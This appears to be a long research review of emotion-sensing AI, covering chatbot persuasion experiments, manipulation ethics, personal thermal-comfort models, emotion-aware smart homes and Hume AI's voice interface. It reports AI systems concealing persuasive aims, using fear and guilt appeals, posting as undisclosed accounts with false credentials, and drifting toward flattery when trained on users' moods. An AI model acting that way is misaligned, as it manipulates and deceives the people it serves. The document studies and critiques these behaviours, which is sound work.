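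Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, avoided the timing problem by assigning disclosures at random. They had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a GPT-5.6 chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by 6.3, half as much as with no disclosure, among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim of persuading them. At least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label, but they did learn something from the instructions.

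The announcement in the headset study gave people less information than that. It revealed which signals the chatbot could read, but not what the chatbot did with them. One participant said afterwards that they knew the chatbot was using their signals but couldn't really tell how.

Revealing an intention to persuade doesn't always weaken persuasion, however. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. When participants were told in advance that it would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than with the standard version. When the chatbot was prevented from using facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The two experiments' results may differ because they covered different subjects, or because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also read that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, which is a good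 reason to distrust it.

### How large the effect could be

The extra 0.57 points of movement in the headset study is about 9.5% of the 1-to-7 scale. For comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly much newer models on British policy issues. In its first two experiments, conversations with the models shifted people's views by 13.9 points out of 100 more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Taken at face value, sensing added about two thirds as much persuasion to GPT-4 Turbo as an entire conversation with a stronger model produces.

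That is hard to believe, even allowing for the different topics and scales. The confidence interval for the headset result runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, or from 1% to 18% of the scale. The true effect is probably towards the lower end, because small studies that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. Research on other kinds of tailoring also suggests caution, since Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that customising AI messages to the recipient persuaded people much more than a single generic message.

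The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no sensors, yet they were 4.6 points more persuasive than champion debaters, probably because they could produce so much material so quickly. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Worryingly, the number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and the people being persuaded mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

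This suggests a more mundane explanation for the headset result, which is that the version with sensing may have made more claims. It asked fewer questions in replies of about the same length, and a chatbot that uses one of its two sentences for a question has less room for claims. Wei and colleagues did not report how many claims each version made, but their transcripts could be used to check.

A much larger field experiment found that a chatbot loses most of its influence when it has to hide its persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared three groups, with 3,160 participants in total. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive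 conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The subject may not have come up often, and a chatbot that must stay unnoticed can't argue very hard. The open conversation also came at the end, when its effect would have been fresh. The chatbot in the field experiment hid its purpose, whereas the one in the headset openly disagreed with people and hid only that it was reading their heart rate and pupils. The field experiment is therefore reassuring about covert political persuasion, but less so about an assistant that reads a customer's mood while she is asking it what to buy, because she has raised the subject herself.

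Wei and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after each conversation, and the effects of persuasion fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Changes of opinion also don't reliably predict what people will do, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

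AI can affect behaviour in the short term. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion works outside such studies.

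### When adapting to feelings is manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation by deception. Exploiting a weakness is also manipulation. Emotion sensing makes persuasion and manipulation harder to tell apart, because an assistant can give good reasons while using a sensor to decide when and how to give them.

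A language coach might detect strain in a learner's voice and slow down. A company's sales assistant might detect that a customer is tiring and hold back its offer until she is too weary to compare prices. It takes some work to explain why the coach is being considerate and the seller manipulative, because both adapt to someone's bodily state and neither has to say anything false.

Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a case in which a nurse has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, poor sleep and money troubles after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. It could use what she has told it to warn her that she needs rest, or to remind her of her unpaid bills when she is least able to refuse the shifts.

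Disclosure doesn't separate the coach from the seller. Few learners would object on finding out that the coach had changed pace without telling them, whereas a seller that explained its method in the terms of service would still be exploiting the customer's tiredness. A more demanding test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew, at that moment, exactly how it worked. The seller would probably fail, because customers who knew it had waited until they were exhausted would be more wary. But failing this test doesn't necessarily make influence manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, yet it lost half its effect when people saw those instructions. Some of them may have discounted sound arguments because they distrusted the source.

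Consent matters more, if it covers the actual use. Someone who lets a headset track her pulse for a fitness game hasn't agreed to let a chatbot use it to persuade her. Wei and colleagues' participants agreed to take part in a study, could stop at any time and received an explanation at the end, although they didn't know about the sensing in the first half. Members of a Reddit debating forum had none of these protections. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a team at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 comments there from 34 undisclosed AI accounts. The accounts tailored their arguments to users' inferred age, gender, ethnicity and politics without informed consent, and some claimed professional authority or personal trauma.

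With proper consent, even exploiting a user's weakness can be acceptable. A woman preparing to ask for a raise might tell her assistant to play a ruthless employer and press hardest whenever her pulse shows she is rattled. The practice should make her harder to pressure in the real meeting.

That example also serves her own goal, but this isn't the decisive difference between the coach and the seller, because good ends don't excuse every method. An app that a man has asked to help him stop smoking is manipulating him if it waits until a coughing fit has frightened him and then quotes an invented statistic, even though he wants to stop. Conversely, an adviser can try to change someone's mind without manipulating them. A doctor whose patient is refusing an operation in a panic may wait until she has calmed down and then explain why she should have it. Like the seller, the doctor times the conversation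 by the other person's feelings, but does so to let the patient think more clearly.

In most of these cases, the best test is whether the adaptation makes the person better or worse at weighing the reasons. The coach and the doctor help with this, while the seller waits until the person can't do it well. False information is wrong on other grounds, since it gives people false claims to weigh.

By this standard, Wei and colleagues' chatbot is hard to classify. It openly took the other side and gave arguments, as a debater would. It also concealed, as instructed, a source of information that participants might have refused to provide. But there is no evidence that it pressed people when they were flustered or tired. Asking fewer questions could have given them less encouragement to think, or it could have made the arguments easier to follow. Whether the chatbot was manipulative as well as secretive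 depends on how it used its guesses. The researchers could check this in their logs, which record the state it inferred and the tone it chose.

A chatbot's success at persuading people also doesn't show whether it manipulated them, because it can manipulate people and fail, or change their minds by fair means. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes an experiment with 10,101 people in which Gemini 3 Pro argued for a position. When told to manipulate, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses. When given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive, it still used them in 8.8%. The frequency of these tactics did not reliably match how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

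Wei and colleagues propose that systems show users when the chatbot has access to sensed data and when it uses the data to adapt its replies. They also want users to be able to switch the sensing off without losing the service, and they want systems to log the signals and instructions behind each reply. They advise that switching sensing off should remove the instructions as well as the data. Their preliminary test supports this, because the instructions alone sometimes changed the replies. An on-screen indicator would do little for a customer who is already exhausted, but a log could help her more because someone else could read it later. For example, an auditor would have good reason to question a sales assistant that detected fatigue in a fifth of its conversations but made three fifths of its offers in them.

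## Smart homes that respond to comfort and anxiety

A smart home can respond to someone's feelings by changing the room, for instance by cooling a bedroom when the sleeper's skin warms up. Engineers have far more experience with temperature than with emotion. Temperature is also easier to study in one important way, because researchers can ask people many times a day whether they want to be warmer, cooler or neither. People can answer in a second, and they state their preference directly, so researchers don't have to infer it from a feeling.

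### Predicting who is too warm

Standards for heating and air conditioning rely largely on the predicted mean vote, a formula that estimates how warm or cold a large group of people would feel on average, based on the air, the radiant heat in the room, and people's clothing and activity. *Personal thermal comfort models with wearable sensors* (Liu, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the formula predicts an individual's sensation correctly only about one time in three.

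Liu and colleagues trained separate models for each of 14 people who worked or studied in Berkeley, California. For two to four weeks, participants wore temperature sensors on the wrist and ankle, a heart-rate strap, and a phone on the wrist to record movement. At least 12 times a day, they reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. The researchers tried 14 machine learning methods on each person's data. Using the best method for each person, they reported a median accuracy of 78%.

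This is less impressive than it sounds, because people wanted no change in 68.5% of their answers. A model can score well by predicting "no change" every time. To correct for this, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c),

where p₀ is the accuracy and p_c is the accuracy expected by chance, given how common each answer is. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.24. One participant wanted no change 87% of the time, and two of the methods reached 87% accuracy for her with a kappa of zero. Even the 78% appears to be the result for a single participant in the middle of the kappa ranking. That person wanted no change 80% of the time, so always predicting "no change" would have been slightly more accurate.

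Tartarini, Schiavon and colleagues (2022), in *Personal comfort models based on a 6-month experiment using environmental parameters*, collected much more data. Over 180 days, 20 people in Singapore gave 13,073 usable answers on a smartwatch, mostly at home because of the pandemic. Most types of model again had a median accuracy of 0.78, but accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across participants. The researchers estimate that a model needs 250 to 300 answers from each person, or six to seven weeks of answering at the rate they requested.

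*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed the Singapore data and added four weeks of answers from 72 office workers with smartwatches and sensor rings. Personal models were 74% accurate on the Singapore data and 78% accurate on the new data, compared with 70% and 75% for always predicting a person's most common answer. One Singapore participant had answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The model for this person was right 224 times, but it missed all six occasions when the person wanted a change, which were the only times a heating system would have needed to act.

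On a score that gives the three answers equal weight, the personal models had a clearer advantage over always predicting the most common answer. They scored 0.51 against about 0.33 in Singapore, and 0.41 against 0.29 in the new data. They had therefore learned something about when people become uncomfortable, but probably not enough to control the heating without supervision. Part of the problem is that there were too few examples. The office workers gave an average of 110 usable answers each, and a person's rarest answer came up only about seven times.

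Hirsch and colleagues mainly tested whether grouping people by personality or by similar past answers would mean a new user had to supply little or no data. The grouped models did no better than simple guessing in either dataset.

Body signals other than skin temperature helped less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues pooled their participants' data and got a kappa of 0.18 from time of day, heart rate and wrist movement. Adding the weather and wrist temperature raised it to 0.43. In Hirsch and colleagues' new data, preference correlated with room temperature at 0.45 and with heart rate at only 0.02. Tartarini and colleagues list heart rate among the most influential inputs to their models, but their method measures how heavily a model relies on an input, not whether the input makes the model more accurate.

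Variation in the time between heartbeats may be more informative than heart rate. *Affect-aware thermal comfort provision in intelligent buildings* (Nkurikiyeyezu, Yokokubo and Lopez, 2019) raised the accuracy of a general model based on this variation from 48% to 96% by adding 400 samples from the user. This is a good argument for calibrating a model to each user, but 96% would be surprising in daily life. Liu and colleagues found that models built from laboratory data typically reach about 90%, compared with about 70% in real settings.

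A home could also learn from what people do, such as turning up the heating, without using body signals. This evidence is ambiguous too. Tartarini and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people switched on a heated chair to ease back pain.

### Recognising occupants by their preferred temperature

A smart home with several occupants needs a way to determine whose preferences to apply. In *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments*, Suman, Rivest and Etemad (2021) describe a system that identifies the occupant from the temperature and humidity that person settles on. For each person and activity, the system stores the average preferred temperature and humidity and how much they vary, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate who is there. They tested it on simulated people who rested, pursued leisure activities and exercised, with only one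 of them at home at a time.

Suppose two people are equally likely to be at home. One prefers 21°C and the other 23°C, each with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the occupant settles on 21.5°C, the odds that it is the first person are

e^(½(1.5² − 0.5²)) = e ≈ 2.7 to 1,

or a probability of 73%. A second independent reading of 21.5°C raises this to 88%. If the occupant's choices don't resemble any stored profile, the system creates a new one.

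The system identified the occupant 98% of the time when there were two possible people and 67% of the time when there were five, compared with 20% for guessing among five. Accuracy fell because preferences overlap more when there are more people. Identifying people in real households would probably be harder, because the simulated people's comfort followed the predicted mean vote formula, which describes real individuals poorly.

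Suman and colleagues present the method partly as an alternative to cameras, which raise privacy concerns. But the method implies that a thermostat's records can reveal who was at home, even if they contain no names or images.

### Reducing anxiety after an accident

Comfort is fairly simple to act on, since someone who is too cold nearly always needs more warmth. *Emotion-Aware Smart Home Automation Based on the eBICA Model* (Yamauchi, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tries to extend home automation to anxiety. The eBICA model describes how emotion and action influence each other. A person's appraisal, or evaluation, of a situation combines with bodily reactions to change their emotional state, which then affects what happens next.

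In the smart-home version, the home has a goal emotion F for its occupant, such as calm. It predicts the appraisal A(a) that would follow each possible action a, and chooses the action that maximises

B(a) = −‖F − A(a)‖.

The home chooses whichever action it predicts will bring the occupant closest to the goal emotion. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner keeps hitting the furniture. The home predicts that steering the robot around the furniture would leave the occupant's anxiety at 3 out of 10, and that a soothing message about a new safety feature would leave it at 2. The rule selects the message even if the feature doesn't exist.

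The model's formula for estimating the occupant's emotion has a related flaw. It is

E(t+1) = (1 − r)E(t) + r(c₁A(t) + c₂S(t) + c₃F(t)),

where E is the estimated emotion, S stands for bodily reactions, r sets how quickly the estimate changes, and the c terms are weights. Because F is in the formula, the home's estimate moves towards the emotion it wants the person to have. With three equal weights of one third and a goal of zero anxiety, someone whose appraisal and body both indicate an anxiety of 9 would eventually register as a 6. The experiment avoided this problem by measuring anxiety with a questionnaire.

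The researchers furnished a classroom as a smart home and recruited 40 people aged 18 to 29. While participants sorted receipts, a robot vacuum cleaner bumped into things around the room and then knocked over a shelf. Participants did two more rounds of work, each lasting three minutes, or four in a longer version of the experiment. They then watched a video about a camera-based system that would stop the robot from hitting furniture, and from then on the robot avoided the shelves. A control group watched an advertisement for a household appliance instead, and their robot kept bumping into things.

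Participants repeatedly completed a standard questionnaire about how anxious they felt at that moment, with scores from 20 to 80.

| Group | People | Average rise after the shelf fell | Average fall after the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance system | 15 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Avoidance system, longer version | 15 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Control | 10 | 9.7 | 3.3 |

Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the automation sped up recovery, but their evidence doesn't show this. They rely on the fact that anxiety fell significantly in the two groups with the avoidance system (p = 0.010 and p = 0.002) but not in the control group (p = 0.195). A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another can easily differ by chance, especially when the second group is smaller. They report no direct comparison of the groups. Based on their averages and standard deviations, the main group's anxiety fell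 by 3 points more than the control group's (95% confidence interval about −4 to 10). In the longer version, the fall was almost the same as in the control group. Recovery with time could therefore explain most or all of the improvement.

The timing of the questionnaire raises another doubt. According to the paper's schedule, participants filled it in straight after the video, before the robot moved again, so the reported fall in anxiety was a response to hearing about a safety system rather than seeing it work. The system didn't exist, and participants learned at the end that an experimenter had been steering the robot by hand. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the video from that of the robot's behaviour.

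The experiment didn't test emotion sensing. Cameras, an EEG device and a wristband recorded the participants, but the researchers left these recordings out of the analysis, and the robot's behaviour changed at a fixed time for everyone. A home would hardly need to detect anxiety in this case, because a robot that has knocked over a shelf should avoid it next time regardless of how anyone feels. Sensing would be more useful when people react differently to the same thing. For example, one person may be glad that the front door unlocks itself as she approaches, while another finds it alarming.

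The researchers also looked for traits that predict who benefits from reassurance. Women who described themselves as emotionally stable felt more relief (p = 0.021). But this was the only one of 48 correlations with a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two.

### When the home and its occupant both learn

Someone who lives with an adaptive home will adapt to it. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021) simulates this with two reinforcement learning programs. One represents the occupant, who earns rewards for progress in resting, leisure and exercise, loses some for abandoning an activity at a bad moment, and loses more for being too hot or cold. The other represents the home, which receives the temperature, the humidity and the occupant's current activity as input and loses a point every time the occupant changes the settings.

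The home is therefore trained to reduce corrections, which are only indirect evidence of discomfort. An occupant who leaves the thermostat alone may be comfortable, have given up on it, or have gone to another room, and the home scores equally well in each case.

The researchers first trained the home with an average occupant, A, and then tried it with others. B produced slightly different amounts of body heat from A during the activities. C and D were comfortable in a narrower range of conditions than A, and also felt relief when they left an activity in an uncomfortable room. C's body heat differed greatly from A's, while D's was similar.

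| Occupant | Steps spent adjusting settings, without and with the smart home | Occupant's average reward, without and with the smart home |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 → 11 | 253 → 260 |
| B | 13 → 8 | 255 → 256 |
| C | 26 → 36 | 264 → 197 |
| D | 22 → 26 | 255 → 201 |

The home halved the time A spent on the settings and also helped B. It made things worse for C, who began to switch between activities and left some of them unfinished. This seems to have become a vicious circle, because the switching gave the home less chance to learn what C wanted during each activity, and the home's wrong guesses gave C more reason to switch. D also switched occasionally.

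The researchers gave C a metabolic rate of 1.8 at rest and 1.15 during exercise, though, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Few real people will differ from the average in this way, so C's results probably exaggerate the problem. D is more realistic and is better evidence that a home can disrupt someone's routine, although the paper's text says D's adjustment time was slightly shorter with the home, which contradicts its table.

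Suman and colleagues also put two occupants in the home together. When A lived with B, who changed the settings more often, the home's choices became biased towards B. If real homes learn in the same way, the person who adjusts the temperature most often will tend to get their way, and a guest who leaves the thermostat alone out of politeness will have no influence. When A lived with C, C stopped switching erratically because the two timed their activities so that they wanted similar conditions at once. The erratic switching returned when the researchers made both of them harder to please.

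The system in the earlier example changed what Bob wanted by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, whereas C wants the same things throughout and only C's habits change. The simulation therefore predicts that a home could alter someone's daily routine without anyone intending it and without changing the person's preferences. The risk is greatest for people unlike those the home was trained on. However, many real people would switch the automation off, which the simulated occupants could not do.

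### What products do in late 2026

In an August press release, LG Electronics (2026) announced that its AI Home analyses schedules, routines, conditions in the home and the use of appliances. The list doesn't include facial expressions, tone of voice or heart rate, although LG has marketed its AI under the name "Affectionate Intelligence", which might suggest that its appliances sense feelings.

LG also introduced ThinQ Claw, a text-based agent that connects appliances with services such as calendars. Users can tell it about their plans or how things are going, and it can remember their likes and dislikes, prepare the air conditioning before they get home, or suggest ways to relax. A user who types that she has had a dreadful day is giving the agent information about her mood. LG says the agent interprets such updates in context, but doesn't report testing how well it recognises moods or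 whether its suggestions help.

ThinQ Claw was still little more than a demonstration in September. At the IFA electronics show in Berlin, visitors could watch a user ask it what to cook for dinner with ingredients on sale at the supermarket, according to Mynavi News' *LGのAIホームは「会話」で動く、IFA 2026で見たスマートホームの現在地* (2026). LG planned to launch the agent, which requires its ThinQ ON hub, in South Korea by the end of 2026, but gave no schedule for other countries.

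Companies have moved faster to connect general chatbots to homes. In July, *챗GPT로 가전도 조작…LG 씽큐, AI홈 창구 넓힌다* (류, 2026) reported that LG had revised its terms to add OpenAI as a recipient of users' personal data. The connection opened in August. People can now ask ChatGPT to check or operate LG appliances, starting with air conditioners and air purifiers (류, 2026, *외부 AI에 문 여는 스마트홈…제미나이가 펫 돌보고, 챗GPT가 가전 제어*).

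The same article covers similar moves by Samsung and Google. Samsung uses Google's Gemini in its SmartThings platform to plan pet care and create household routines. Its privacy policy allows Gemini to analyse information about the home and its devices, what users type, pet profiles, and camera images. Google has published a standard connection that lets outside assistants, including Claude, see which rooms and devices a home contains, control the devices, and analyse past activity there.

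These connections are meant for running appliances and looking after pets, not for inferring people's emotions. But general chatbots can already infer a good deal about a user's mood from what she writes, and a record of her home's devices could add to this. If the kitchen light has come on at three every morning for a week, an assistant might reasonably take this as a sign that someone is too worried to sleep, although they may be getting up to look after a new puppy.

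## How a home differs from a conversation

An assistant that infers that someone is awake at 3 a.m. because she is worried could warm her bedroom or ask her what is wrong. Unlike a warmer room, a conversation may change what she thinks. The clearest evidence that emotional rewards can do harm comes from chatbots. After training on simulated users' moods, they became more likely to endorse people who were in the wrong. The home experiments found no comparable effect, but they hardly looked for one, so they are weak evidence that homes are safer.

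| | Home | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What can it change? | Heat, light, sound and appliances | What the user reads, and through that what she believes and does |
| Can it fully meet the want? | Often, since a room can be warm enough | For facts, yes; for praise or reassurance, rarely |
| Can anyone check success apart from the feeling? | Partly, with a thermometer or a meter | For a sum, yes; for advice about a quarrel, hardly |
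| How often do signals arrive? | All day, even when nobody is addressing the home | Mostly once per message |
| How clear is their cause? | Often unclear, because much else is going on | Clearer, because a reaction usually follows a particular reply |
| How many people share the result? | Everyone in the room | One reader, though other people may live with the consequences |
| How easily can the user correct it? | By turning a dial, if she notices and has access to it | By objecting, if she knows that the answer is wrong |

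A home has the greatest advantage over a conversation when the user wants something physical and limited. It is worse for identifying what caused a reaction, because a racing pulse in a kitchen could come from the heating, the stairs, a phone call or a pan of burning onions. A home system collects far more readings than a chatbot does, but a thousand readings taken during one phone call are little more useful than one.

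Correcting the system is not as simple as turning a dial. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who repeatedly get mistimed or intrusive help tend to ignore the assistant's suggestions or switch the feature off. Switching it off stops the problem but gives the system no information about whether the help was late, too pushy or simply unwanted.

### Comfort and candour

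Suppose, with invented numbers, that an occupant's comfort at a temperature of T degrees Celsius is

C(T) = 10 − (T − 22)².

The comfort signal is 10 at 22°C, 9 at 21°C or 23°C, and 1 at 25°C. A home that maximises this signal will heat a cold room to 22°C and stop, because further heating would lower it. In this case, maximising the signal also gives the occupant what she wants.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel in which he was in the wrong. He scores a candid reply 4 and an endorsement 8, so endorsing him doubles the score without changing the facts of the quarrel. If e is how far the chatbot excuses him, from 0 to 1, and his score is 4 + 4e, the score keeps rising until the chatbot excuses him completely, with no indication of where it should have stopped.

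A peak also limits the damage from a faulty sensor. Suppose the home's reading is 1 point too high for every degree above 22°C and 1 point too low for every degree below. It then maximises

10 − (T − 22)² + (T − 22),

which peaks at 22.5°C. The room is half a degree too warm, and the occupant loses a quarter of a point of comfort. A chatbot choosing between candour and endorsement has no such cushion, because an error that reverses the order of the two scores also reverses the answer.

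However, this contrast is between kinds of wants, and both kinds occur in homes and in conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot for the time of a train wants it once, and much of what people want from a home is unlike temperature. Xuan and colleagues sort preferences about proactive assistants into five categories: when to interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much control the user keeps, how the assistant talks, and how it adapts to different places and activities. Some of these are easy to check if the user states them as rules. For instance, someone can check a purchase log to see whether the assistant asked before spending more than $50, although there is no meter for whether a reminder came at a good moment.

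One assistant learned general patterns from 1,000 simulated people, then adapted to each real user through simple feedback. In a study with 34 participants, people reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. These reports are encouraging for personalisation, but they describe how people felt about the assistant and don't show whether its help did them any good.

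### How a home can go wrong

A tenant has an unopened letter from a court on his kitchen table, and his pulse rises every evening when he sees it. A smart home designed to calm him could turn the lights amber and play slow music. This might well lower his pulse each night, but he could leave the letter unopened until its deadline had passed. The home would have told him nothing false, but like a flattering chatbot, it would have made him feel better without addressing the cause of his stress.

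The right amount of anxiety, unlike cold, depends on what there is to be anxious about. The home in the shelf experiment was meant to choose whatever action brought its occupant closest to a goal emotion, and it had no way to represent that dependence. If the tenant had asked for help winding down before bed, the amber light would be reasonable. Otherwise, the home would do better to treat his pulse as weak evidence that something is wrong, and perhaps ask him about it.

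Even temperature loses its protection if the occupant's preferences can move. Suppose her preferred temperature shifts each week by a tenth of the gap between it and the room's temperature. A home that always stays 1°C below her current preference will lower that preference by 0.1°C a week. After 30 weeks she prefers 19°C, and the room is at 18°C. Her comfort has read 9 out of 10 throughout. By her original standard, the room now scores

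10 − (18 − 22)² = −6.

This is a milder version of what happened to Bob, who sincerely approved of conspiracy theories after a system converted him. Getting used to a cooler home may be harmless, or even welcome because it lowers the heating bill, but it may be dangerous for someone old or ill. The comfort signal doesn't show which case applies.

The home might have a reason to let the temperature drift if an energy company runs it. Suppose the company values each degree below 22°C at w points. It maximises

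10 − (T − 22)² + w(22 − T),

which peaks at T = 22 − w/2. With w = 2, the room is at 21°C and few people would mind. With w = 6, it is at 19°C, where comfort has fallen to 1, and many people would override the system.

The company could use an affect sensor to learn how cool it can keep each flat before the tenant complains. If one tenant reaches for the dial when her comfort falls below 6, and her neighbour only when his falls below 1, the company can hold her flat at 20°C and his at 19°C. He gets the colder flat because he complains less. This is a form of targeting that needs no conversation. Some tenants would gladly agree to a cooler flat in return for a lower bill, and "prioritize energy efficiency over convenience" is one of Xuan and colleagues' examples of a preference. But here the company relies on the neighbour's patience without asking whether he agrees.

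### Partners, children and guests

People who share a living room also share its temperature. Suppose Ana is most comfortable at 20°C and Ben at 24°C, and each loses comfort by the same formula as before. At 22°C, both score 6. Taking turns would be worse, since each would score 10 half the time and −6 the other half, for an average of 2. With music, taking turns would be better, because neither would enjoy hearing two songs at once.

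Now suppose the home has to learn these preferences from people's reactions. It starts with an estimate of 22°C for everyone, then adjusts each person's estimate according to how reliable its readings of them are. Ben is expressive, so his estimate moves 80% of the way to his true preference, reaching 23.6°C. Ana is hard to read, so hers moves only 20% of the way, to 21.6°C. The home sets the temperature midway between the two estimates, at 22.6°C, where Ben scores 8.0 and Ana 3.2. This favours Ben, although nobody programmed the home to do so and giving less weight to unreliable readings is sound statistics. It would be fairer to ask Ana what temperature she likes.

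Some people in a home are easier for an assistant to read than others, for reasons unrelated to how much they care. By default, the service described in Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* scores expressions for only the two largest faces in an image. In a family of four, that could leave out whoever is sitting furthest from the camera. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, which covers an older service that closed in June 2026, warned that predictions were more accurate for English than for other languages. The company also cites a five-country study in which sounds such as laughs and sighs conveyed some meanings shared across cultures and others specific to one. A grandmother who speaks Tagalog to the family may therefore have less influence on what the assistant does than her English-speaking grandson.

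Control of the settings creates another inequality. In the simulation of two occupants sharing a smart home, the home's choices shifted towards the preferences of whoever adjusted the settings more often. Research reviewed by Xuan and colleagues finds that people differ in how much initiative they welcome from a smart speaker, and that the social situation affects whether they want it to speak. One partner may like spoken reminders that the other hates, and either might object to a reminder about a clinic appointment during dinner with friends.

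A small child often has the strongest feelings in the house, so a home assistant that added up how good or bad everyone felt might well skip her bedtime because she was upset. Her distress still matters as evidence, since she may be afraid of the dark or have a fever, but her parents have to decide what to do about it.

Guests may not know that the home is sensing anything. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles*, from Hume AI's companion nonprofit, call for informed consent from the people whom an empathic technology affects. By that standard, the consent of whoever bought the speaker isn't enough. A system could be designed to ignore visitors, but it would first have to recognise them as visitors, which may take more sensing. Residents don't consent just by living there, either. A record showing that a woman grows tense whenever her partner comes home might help her recognise a problem,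 but he might also use it to control her.

Private conversations affect absent people too. If a chatbot tells a man that he was right to stop speaking to his sister, she bears some of the consequences. The system knows about her feelings only from his account, so a reward based on his mood gives hers no weight.

### A voice that listens for feelings

Voice assistants can sense a user continuously, as a home does, but they act mainly through what they say, as a chatbot does. Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) is a useful example because the company documents much of how it works. Businesses build EVI into their own products, and Marketplace (2024) reported that Lawyer.com was using Hume's technology on its phone line.

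EVI measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of speech, according to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*. The company's own model can write the replies, but developers can also connect an outside language model such as Claude or GPT, and the EVI 4-mini version requires one. The outside model doesn't receive the user's audio. Instead, according to Hume AI's *Prompt Engineering for EVI*, the system scores 48 kinds of vocal expression and adds the three most likely ones to the transcript as text. If a user says "I'm fine", the language model might receive those words plus "quite anxious, moderately sad, slightly tired". It writes a reply, and Hume's speech model speaks it in a suitable tone. Developers who connect their own server can get numerical scores, such as 0.1 for sadness and 0.2 for joy in Hume AI's sample code.

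The labels describe how the user sounds to other people. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* explains that a score reflects the model's confidence that human observers would hear a given expression, and doesn't imply that the speaker is feeling the emotion. The warning is sensible, because outside raters' judgements of arousal matched speakers' own reports poorly on unscripted monologues. But it is easy to forget. In one of the prompting guide's examples, the labels include "very anxious", and the assistant replies that it sounds as though the user is feeling some anxiety.

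The guide also contains a sample instruction, which developers can change. It tells the language model to avoid mentioning the labels, show sympathy if the user sounds sad, entertain a bored user, and acknowledge an extremely angry user's rage but "seek to calm". Suppose a caller is furious because a company charged her twice. A refund would probably calm her, but so might a gentle voice and a promise to look into it. Judging the assistant by how she sounds at the end of the call gives it little incentive to choose the refund, especially if refunds take longer. The guide also suggests better uses, which treat the voice as evidence that something needs attention, such as alerting the developer's system when a caller is very frustrated or explaining an idea in more depth when a user sounds doubtful.

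Inferring emotions from voices has also become cheap. In November 2026, Hume launched a service that answers questions about a recording, such as whether a customer sounds frustrated. Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's figures, including an average cost of $0.28 per 1,000 questions. At that price, checking for frustration every five seconds would cost about 20 cents an hour. In an initial evaluation, the model agreed with a listening panel's average judgement 70.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for individual raters, but this too measures agreement with listeners rather than with what the customer feels.

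### What Hume has published about training

In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* (2022), Hume's founder, Alan Cowen, argued that algorithms should recognise emotional behaviour as a sign that something had gone right or wrong, and should get better at making people happy over time. The first idea uses people's expressions as evidence, but the second could easily turn them into a training target, depending on how a developer measures happiness.

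Hume AI's *Introducing Hume's Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* (2024) says that the company trained EVI on human reactions to optimise for "positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction", and that EVI continuously learned from users' reactions. In the same month, Biometric Update quoted Cowen criticising human ratings as superficial and error-prone, and arguing for AI that learns directly from "proxies of human happiness". Taken literally, these statements describe using signs of emotion as a training target.

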